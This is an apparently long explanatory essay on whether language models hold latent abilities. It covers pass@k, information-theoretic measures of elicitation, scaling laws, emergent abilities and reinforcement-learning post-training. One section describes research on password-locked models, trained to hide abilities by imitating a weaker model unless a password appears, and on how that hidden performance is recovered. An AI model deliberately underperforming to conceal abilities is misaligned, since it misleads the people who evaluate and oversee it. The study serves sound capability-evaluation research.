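Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a sample. They generate n attempts, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and ask how often a random selection of k from the n would include at least one correct attempt:

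estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 1 of 20 attempts is correct, a random ten of the 20 will include it half the time, so the estimate of pass@10 is 50 per cent. Putting p = 1/20 into the first formula instead gives 40 per cent, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

Pass@k can distinguish between models that have the same ordinary score. For example, two models may each get 10 per cent on a test with one attempt per question. If the first always solves the same tenth of the questions and never the others, its score with 100 attempts will still be 10 per cent. If the second has a one-in-ten chance of solving any question on each attempt, its score will rise to nearly 100 per cent. Only the second model has much latent ability in this sense.

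But a model can also get a high pass@k by guessing. On multiple-choice questions with four options, ten random guesses include at least one right answer 94 per cent of the time. When the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses include it 63 per cent of the time. A high pass@k is much better evidence when the answer is a working program or a complete proof, because guessing almost never produces one.

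### Counting the information that comes from outside

Even when one of the attempts is correct, someone or something has to pick it out. Information theory measures this contribution in bits. One bit settles a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, so three bits pick out one of eight equally likely candidates. In general, picking out an answer to which the model gives probability p takes

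log2(1/p) bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same quantity as the length of the shortest code for the answer when the code is based on the model's predictions. The higher the probability the model assigns to the answer, the shorter the code.

| Probability of the answer | Bits needed to pick it out |
|---|---|
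| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | about 7 |
| 1 in a million | about 20 |
| 1 in a billion | about 30 |

For the untrained model and its 500-token proof, the number is about 7,800 bits. That is exactly what it takes to spell out the proof token by token from a list of 50,000. Anyone who managed to pick this proof out of the model's output would have supplied the whole of it. If a trained model gives the same proof a probability of one in a million, only 20 bits have to come from outside, and the model accounts for the rest. (This flatters the trained model a little, since some of the saving comes from knowing how mathematicians write.)

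So an evaluator has to compare the number of bits the user supplied with the number the task would take without the model. A question whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 takes about ten bits. Someone who picks the right number out of a thousand blind guesses supplies all of them and has answered the question himself, but ten bits would be a tiny part of a long proof. In the invented example of the 100 tasks, a user who picked the best of five answers supplied up to 2.3 bits per task, which is very little for writing a program but enough to decide a multiple-choice question.

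The source of the bits also matters. A proof-checking program can supply about 20 bits by rejecting almost a million wrong proofs and accepting the right one, even though it contains no information about that particular theorem. The ability then belongs to the model together with the checker and the computing budget. A mathematician who picks the right proof because she already knows it supplies just as many bits, but she and the model have done nothing together that she couldn't have done alone. The step-by-step checker for the 20-step problem also supplies 20 bits, and it saves so many attempts because it supplies one at each step instead of all of them at the end.

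Prompts carry information too. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, credit a model with an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively provide the ability itself. In their example, translating single words from French, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Counting bits makes this distinction more exact, because a dictionary contains far more information than a one-line instruction.

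However, the bit count measures how much information came from outside the model, not how hard that information was to find. A suggestion to try a particular substitution may take only ten bits to express and still be the one idea everybody had missed. A low count shows that the model supplied most of the text of a solution, but a person may still have supplied the insight.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

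Nobody knows in advance which abilities an ordinary model has, so researchers can't be sure whether an ability they bring out was already there, or whether one they fail to bring out is missing. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained open models of about 7 billion parameters to do a task well when a password appeared in the prompt, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password, and compared the result with how well the models did when given it.

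Greenblatt and colleagues did this for programming problems, competition mathematics, explaining the mistakes in faulty code, and multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. When they trained the locked models on good example answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that called for a long answer, and 512 examples worked little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. They suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter, which fits the fact that a choice among four letters carries at most two bits.

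Training on examples from one area also usually recovered the ability in others, even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password. Examples in one subject probably couldn't have taught the model all the rest, so this is good evidence that the training released something already present. Training on examples from an area that the researchers had never locked didn't work well.

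Recovery was incomplete in two situations. When explaining mistakes in code, the models stayed well below the level they reached with the password, probably because they could not imitate the reference explanations closely. This gap almost disappeared when the examples came from the model's own hidden behaviour. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked models became better than that model but often remained far below their own hidden level. The second result is a problem for claims about very advanced abilities, because nobody can write good examples of a task that no person or system can yet do well.

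Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the abilities without any good examples, by letting the models make attempts and rewarding the correct ones. This often worked for code and for explaining mistakes. In mathematics it worked poorly when the locked model was imitating a weak model with 1 billion parameters, because the weak model solved so few problems that there were hardly any successes to reward. When the locked model had learned to produce random tokens, reward training recovered nothing, even though the hidden ability was still in the model and the right password would have brought it out at once.

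These results date from 2024. Hidden abilities that arise naturally may be harder to find. Greenblatt and colleagues had recently trained the models to do the tasks well, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to recover. To check this, they trained very small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock in place from the beginning. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had acquired the lock later, but still little. They did not test how much of the abilities clever prompting could recover, because they had not tried to protect the locks against it.

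### Abilities that researchers planted

Donoway and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They wanted a measurement that would come out differently depending on whether training elicits an ability or teaches it, even when the two cases begin and end with the same test scores. Their measure, excess description length, starts by going through the training examples in order. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits the correct answer costs under the model's current predictions. They add these up and subtract what the same number of new answers would cost under the finished model:

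EDL = total cost of the n training answers − n × average cost of a new answer after training

The difference is the amount of information in the examples that the model has absorbed and can use on new questions.

Suppose a training set has 100 questions, each with 16 possible answers, so that encoding an answer takes four bits if the model is guessing at random. If the model can already do the task and only has to learn which task is intended, the first answer takes four bits and the model predicts the rest correctly, so the excess description length is about four bits. If the model has to learn the task from nothing, and the bits needed per answer fall evenly from four to zero over the 100 questions, the excess description length is about 200 bits. If the answers are random, each one takes four bits during training, but the finished model still needs four bits for each new answer, so the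 excess description length is zero. Training on random answers may take a lot of computation, and the model may even memorise them, but it learns nothing that helps it answer new questions.

One example can be enough for elicitation because it shows the model which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that a correct reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example settles which kind of reply the task calls for without teaching addition. A yes/no label can provide more than one bit when it is very surprising, but it can't do so on average, so they go too far in suggesting that it generally can.

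Donoway and colleagues expect training that elicits a latent ability to leave a different trace from training that teaches a new one as the training set grows. In elicitation, the information absorbed per example falls from the start, because the first few examples are nearly enough to bring out the ability. In teaching, it may rise at first, because a model can't make sense of a task with several components until it has seen most of them. A model that is learning a new ability may also have to learn how to format its answers. It picks up the format quickly, which can look like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

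In the most useful experiment in *Bits That Count* (2026), the researchers took a task that a model would normally have to learn and first taught the model an underlying skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. Training on the task then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information, and the traces changed from those of teaching to those of elicitation. Because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill, they could tell that the skill caused the difference. The paper reports the same patterns for several families and sizes of model, on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. So far, the researchers have developed the measure only for supervised fine-tuning. Its value changes with the training procedure, so comparing two models is fair only if both are trained the same way.

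### How small a change can be enough

If a small change to a model produces a large improvement, most of the ability must already have been in the model. Several groups have tried to find how small the change can be.

One approach limits the number of parameters that training may adjust. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent, in models with billions of parameters. The experimenters chose these parameters at random, which makes the result more convincing, because searching for the best ones would have added information to the model that the parameter count would not include.

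In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers in a model from the Qwen2.5 family with about 8 billion parameters. The model then scored 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of ordinary text, which is too little space to hold a course in arithmetic. Part of the 91 per cent reflects what the model could already do before this training. On harder tests, including maths competition problems, Morris and colleagues got 90 per cent of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. Supervised fine-tuning needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well, perhaps because a model that learns from written examples also has to absorb their wording.

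Counting changed parameters doesn't help much with measuring other kinds of changes, such as a better prompt. This had become a problem for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Supporters pointed to how few examples, how few changed parameters or how short a prompt it took to adapt a model, but it was unclear how to compare these measures.

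Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them all on one scale. They define the complexity of a task, at a chosen level of performance, as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches that level. They then define it again for programs that may use a given model. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

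I(task; model) = C(task) − C(task | model)

If the shortest program for solving school mathematics problems is enormous, but a very short one is enough when it can use a model, then nearly everything needed is in the model. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, but any working program sets an upper limit, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones. Some of their programs contained a compressed prompt, others a compressed set of training examples, and others changes to the model's parameters. They counted all the bits in each program except those in standard software libraries.

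Before any adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples at medium lengths, and changes to the model's parameters among the longest. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

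The same methods did almost nothing for a model with random parameters. An untrained copy of Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 67.6 per cent for the pretrained one. This control shows that the ability was not in the programs.

Their measurements also show that an ability can be latent only up to a certain level. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2 per cent with a program of half a kilobyte but needed about 151 kilobytes to reach 78.4 per cent, and even the largest programs improved little on that. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best score on GSM8K only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the whole model, so the last part of its improvement may have come from outside the model. After the developers' own post-training, however, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped the models. This may be partly the effect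 of practice, since the developers had included training material for these tests.

### What a small change proves

All these measurements rely on the fact that a change can't carry more information than its own length. If a task takes millions of bits to specify and a 208-bit change gets a model to do it, the rest of the information must have come from somewhere else, and the model is usually the only possible source. This holds however clever the search for those 208 bits was and however much computation it took.

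A short program is evidence of latent ability only if it also runs in a reasonable time, but the definition of task complexity used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues puts no limit on this. A program of a few thousand bits can list every possible proof in order of length and check each one. Given unlimited time, it will prove any theorem that has a proof, without a language model or any mathematical skill. Legg and Hutter's point about trying a vast number of solutions applies here too. The programs Vergara-Browne and colleagues use do run in a reasonable time, since they mostly prompt or fine-tune a model and then run it normally.

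The length of a change also doesn't show how hard it was to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the finished program, not the procedure that produced it. The change Morris and colleagues made consists of only 13 numbers, but they found them through reinforcement learning, which requires problems and a way to score the attempts. Such an ability is latent for a developer who has training data and access to the parameters, but a user who can only type into a chat window can't use it until somebody finds the change and publishes it.

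The measured size of a change also depends on the method used. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss earlier researchers who compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, that would still be 3 billion bits. The largest training set in the Vergara-Browne experiments took up only about 30 million bits, and a program could simply have included that training set. All such figures are upper limits, and a better method may lower them by a factor of a hundred.

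A model can have a latent ability without understanding the task. Donoway and colleagues stress that their measure tracks how well a model predicts, and a model could predict well by recognising patterns or by remembering similar problems from its training text. If a small change brings out an ability, the ability was already in the model, but this does not show how it got there or how well it will work on unfamiliar problems.

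### Why failure proves little

One successful method is enough to show that a model had an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is difficult to show that a model lacks one, because a prompt that nobody has tried might still bring it out.

Researchers have previously drawn the wrong conclusion from failing to bring out an ability. One group proposed to call an ability superficial only if it could be brought out by training just the last layer of a model, which turns its internal calculations into token probabilities. This didn't work well for GSM8K, so the group concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared this method with their own on Olmo3-7B and found that last-layer training needed longer programs than necessary and gave lower scores. A small change could bring out much of the ability, but not one confined to the last layer.

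Repeated failures can still show that success is unlikely. If a model gives no correct answer in 1,000 independent attempts, its chance of success per attempt is very likely below 0.3 per cent, because a higher chance would have produced at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. This limit applies only to that prompt and sampling method. A different instruction could lead the model to answer correctly often, as the password did in the locked models.

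Failure to elicit an ability is stronger evidence that the ability is missing if the same method has already recovered abilities that researchers had hidden or planted. If a few good examples restore nearly every hidden skill in a model, but the same number does nothing for a new task, there is some reason to think the model lacks the new ability. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the hidden or planted skill resembles the one in question. It is fairly convincing when both skills are kinds of school mathematics, but much less so when the ability in question is spread across many parts of a model and depends on the context in complicated ways.

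This puts the burden of proof on those who say that general intelligence is already in the models and only needs bringing out. They can support the claim for a particular task by showing that a small change lets the model do it, and by reporting what it took to find and run that change. Critics can't refute the claim as decisively, because any failure may be the fault of the method. Most of this evidence comes from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, translation and other tasks that have a score. The methods need a score to determine which attempt was correct and how many bits it took to choose it, so they are hard to apply to complaints like Mollick's that a website was accurate but dull.

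## What larger training runs add

Elicitation can only bring out abilities that earlier training put into a model. People who think today's models have hidden general intelligence and people who expect it from larger runs may therefore agree that abilities come from training, and disagree only about whether past runs were large enough. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a similar, simplified account of AI development. A developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to elicit the abilities that pretraining created.

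Larger training runs make models better at predicting text, and researchers can forecast by how much. Researchers are less able to say how better prediction turns into abilities, or whether enough of it would result in AGI.

### Scaling laws

Developers measure a model's prediction error with a number called the loss. For each token in a test text, they take the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and average over all the tokens. This is the same measure as in the previous section, which used bits, and one unit of loss equals about 1.44 bits. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

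A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss of a large training run from the results of smaller ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters and a limited number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers still base their predictions for pretraining on this formula.

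Hoffmann and colleagues also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with ten times as much computation can raise both N and D by a factor of about 3.2, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties then shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.86. If the developer used all the extra computation for more parameters and kept the text the same, the predicted loss would fall only to 1.89.

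This need for balance was the main practical finding. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this advice to their use of results from models that had not finished training. Chinchilla showed that the advice had led to weaker models than the same computation could produce. It used about as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. A larger training run therefore need not produce a larger model, and developers now often train small models on far more text than the formula recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

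The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of each dot in a figure by Hoffmann and colleagues, then fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded one exponent too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. Their constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The new constants are consistent with Chinchilla's ratio. With them, the model's predicted loss is 1.97, falling to 1.92 with ten times the computation and 1.89 with a hundred times.

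The correction supports the advice about balance, but it also shows that the lowest possible loss is poorly known. The estimate of that loss, E, rose from 1.69 to 1.82, a change about twice as large as the predicted improvement from ten times as much computation.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

The fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 is 4 per cent of the total. But if the original estimate of E is right, no model could remove 1.69 of that total, and the larger run removes 29 per cent of the rest. With the corrected constants, it removes about a third of the loss that a model could remove.

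Small differences per token also add up over a long text. The larger model in this example would give a typical 500-token passage a probability more than a quadrillion times higher than the smaller one would. Specifying the passage would therefore take about 50 fewer bits of information from outside the model.

The average loss also doesn't show which tokens improved. Most tokens are easy to predict from spelling, grammar and the topic, while a few depend on getting a calculation or an inference right. Suppose the whole improvement fell on one token in every hundred. The model could then raise the probability it gives those tokens from about one in 1,300 to almost one, and it would be able to do something new even though the average had barely changed. Real improvements are more spread out, but the loss alone doesn't show how spread out they are.

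Chinchilla and Gopher show that a small difference in loss can matter. The formula predicts a gap of only 0.03 to 0.06, depending on which constants are used, but their MMLU scores differed by more than seven points.

Loss can also fall without any improvement on a particular task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39 per cent) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Details of the test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make predictions of task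 performance more reliable. For now, a forecast of the next run's loss is weak evidence of whether the model will have a particular ability.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Sudden jumps have drawn the most attention because they suggest that a larger model might gain an ability its predecessor showed no sign of. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but scores rose sharply once the models reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 computing operations in training.

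Results on the Word in Context test have encouraged people who expect scaling to be enough. In this test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such redesign, after training with roughly eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

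Some elicitation methods can also start to work only at a certain scale. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters, and that fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks. Other researchers soon got instruction fine-tuning to work in smaller models of a different design, so these thresholds aren't fixed. But a technique that fails on one model may still work on its successor, which is another reason to be careful about concluding that an ability is missing.

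In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that researchers had created the sudden jumps in ability by their choice of score. For example, a model might get credit for a five-digit answer only if all five digits are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will score 3 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit it will score 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will score 77 per cent. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones where possible before calling an ability emergent.

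Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks, small models gave the correct answers steadily higher probabilities while their test scores stayed close to chance. A model that fails such a task may be much closer to success than its score indicates. The model that gets half its digits right would have about a 96 per cent chance of producing the complete answer at least once in 100 independent attempts, whereas 100 blind guesses at a five-digit number would almost never include it. On Li and Liu's scale, the ability is rare but reachable, and a larger training run makes it dependable.

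This explanation doesn't cover every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, using two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct choice. Even these measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain point, and then improved.

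Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest that sudden jumps in ability can come from random variation between training runs. Training starts from random parameter values, so two runs of the same size can turn out differently. On some tasks, the runs split into those that learn the task and those that do not. The share that learn it rises gradually as models get larger, but someone who trains only one model at each size may see a sudden jump. Zhao and colleagues found this on artificial tasks and on grammar and multiple-choice questions, even with continuous measures. If the same happens in the largest models, which are too expensive to train many times, a model could lack an ability partly by chance, when another run of the same size would have learned it.

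### When fine-tuning succeeds and prompting fails

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict an ability before any available model scored better than chance. They used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and took copies saved at many points during pretraining, which they ordered from weak to strong by pretraining loss. They tested the copies with a few worked examples in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning on the task.

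With either method, scores stayed flat among the weaker models and then began to rise. Snell and colleagues described the pattern with a simple formula:

score = S × max(T − L, 0) + F

The analysis treats a model's score as flat until its pretraining loss falls to the threshold at which the ability appears, after which the score rises at a rate set by a separate parameter. Fine-tuning moved this threshold towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, for instance, some models that could do almost nothing when prompted did much better after fine-tuning. Models of different sizes behaved alike if they had the same pretraining loss.

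They then used only the smallest models to predict when prompting would start to work in the larger ones. On GSM8K and MMLU, they could predict this for models trained with up to about four times as much computation, and on two other tests, about twice as much. They also applied the method to a difficult set of programming problems on which Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 0.16 per cent. They predicted that a model of the same kind would begin to solve them at around 325 billion parameters, but had no way to check.

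The models most relevant to the question of latent ability are those that fail when prompted but succeed after fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability these models already have or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused. The amount of data needed suggests that the models learn at least some of the ability during fine-tuning. A single example was often enough to unlock the abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden, whereas the smallest useful sets in the work by Snell and colleagues often had a few hundred. Donoway and colleagues' measure of how much a model learns from each further example could help settle this.

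The weakest models in the series failed even after fine-tuning on all the data. They had seen the same kind of text as the successful models, but they had fewer parameters or less pretraining. Larger runs had therefore added something that this amount of fine-tuning could not replace. More examples might have lowered the threshold again, so the result holds only for the amount of data used. It is still good evidence that scale does more than make existing abilities easier to reach.

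### Trends in scores, computation and loss

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. However, the change came five months before the first reasoning models were released.

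The difference between 14 and 6 points is only a rough measure of what reasoning added, because developers probably turn their best base models into reasoning models, which leaves weaker ones in the other group. But so large a gap is hard to explain by pretraining alone.

Developers seldom publish how much computation they use, so outsiders estimate it. Researchers at Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on most tests, and Epoch describes its gains over GPT-4 on the benchmarks of the time as dramatic. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used training computation differently rather than using more of it.

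OpenAI's figures from November 2026 give a more direct view of pretraining. They show the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of its base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft then measured its MAI-2 base model on the same text, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* on his blog, thezvi. The table converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming the companies used natural logarithms.

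| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What the developer links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% | None given |
| An unnamed OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematics problems |

These numbers are lower than Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so the two scales can't be compared. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

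The graph shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's claim that new abilities mainly come from better prediction, though Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell quickly again.

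The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so a better model could show the same loss per token as an older one. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, suggests measuring the loss per byte of text instead, which would avoid the problem. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

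Differences in training data can also distort the comparison. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data. OpenAI's models from 2022 and 2026 surely learned from different data. A model that had seen more code would do better on this test without necessarily being better at anything else. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind made the related criticism that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

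A real fall in loss can come from a better method as well as from a larger run. OpenAI attributes the rapid improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computation, with a smaller contribution from AI systems that helped to design the models. The 2022 formula describes how loss falls when a developer scales up one fixed method. A better method changes the formula's constants, and OpenAI hasn't published the information needed to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale.

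The mathematics results are Pachocki's best evidence that pretraining matters. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began after it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but points out that everything else was improving too, so the lower loss may not have been the cause. Pachocki doesn't describe a direct test, which would give an older base model the same post-training and thinking time as the new one and compare them on the same problems.

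### Whether scaling will be enough

Pachocki comes close to the view that better pretraining will lead to general intelligence, although he counts new research as well as larger runs. He also wants developers to agree on limits before they go much further. The Word in Context test supports this view, because researchers thought the model needed a new design, but a larger run was enough. But this is only one small task, and most of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined didn't improve steadily with lower loss.

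Demis Hassabis expects scaling to be an essential part of AGI but thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be needed. Yann LeCun argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence at any size, and that a system has to learn how the physical world works from richer data than text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did much to establish scaling as a strategy, said in late 2025 that the field was returning to an age of research. He thinks today's models generalise far worse than people do and that making them a hundred times larger wouldn't fix that.

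In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then, but how much this counts against the survey depends on what respondents meant by "current approaches". Reasoning models already existed, so they could have had reinforcement learning in mind as well as pretraining, in which case most of the later progress is relevant. If they meant only larger pretraining runs, the record to late 2025 mostly supports them, since GPT-5 outdid GPT-4.5 with less training computation and base models seem to have changed little.

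Some of the most impressive results are weak evidence about scaling either way. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, depended heavily on its harness. In late November 2026, thezvi reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, before Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. Such a result is strong evidence against the view that current approaches would stall well before research mathematics. But it doesn't show how much of the ability came from the size of the training run, and the survey asked about AGI, which requires far more than mathematics.

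The base models of 2026 are more relevant, because both their loss and their abilities changed a great deal within a year. Astra also came from what was then OpenAI's largest training run. These results should make the 76 per cent less confident, even on the narrow reading of their answer. But they can't settle the question while OpenAI credits the same models to research, reinforcement learning and computation together.

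The doubters' best remaining argument is about learning from experience, where GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. More pretraining can teach a model to make better use of notes or a long context. But as long as developers freeze the parameters when training ends, a larger run won't let the model keep learning in the way the test requires. That would take a change of method, the kind of further idea Hassabis's position allows for.

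## Whether post-training reveals abilities or creates them

If OpenAI's base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, post-training probably accounts for most of the difference between the finished models. It may have brought out abilities the base models already had, or created new ones.

Most research on this question studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks the model's attempts, for example by checking a sum against a known answer or running tests on code. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problems, and a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information on average, so it is reasonable to suspect that the solutions come from the base model.

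### How far a reward can move an answer

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)

The average is over the trained model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that becomes ten times more likely therefore gets a larger penalty than one that becomes twice as likely.

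At the best solution, nobody can improve the total by moving a little probability from one answer to another. That is only possible if the reward minus β times the logarithm comes to the same number for every answer. A correct answer with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with a reward of 0 must then have logarithms that differ by 1/β, which gives

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

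where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

With β at 0.2, training multiplies the weight of a correct answer by exp(1/0.2), or about 148. If the base model gives a correct answer 1 per cent of the time, the answer's weight rises to 1.48, against 0.99 for all the wrong answers together, so the trained model gives it about 60 per cent of the time. A correct answer with a probability of one in a million rises only to about 0.015 per cent, or one in 6,700. In that case, training has supplied about 7 of the 20 bits needed to pick out the answer. Li and Liu use this result to argue that training held close to the base model mostly elicits abilities the base model already has.

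A developer can weaken the penalty by lowering β. At 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, and even the one-in-a-million answer becomes almost certain. But training can only reward attempts the model makes. With eight attempts at each problem, the model will produce the one-in-a-million answer about once in 125,000 passes through the problems. The usual algorithms compare each attempt with the others in its group, so when all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. In practice, the lack of successful attempts often limits training more than the penalty does, and several of the experiments below used no penalty at all.

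### One attempt or many

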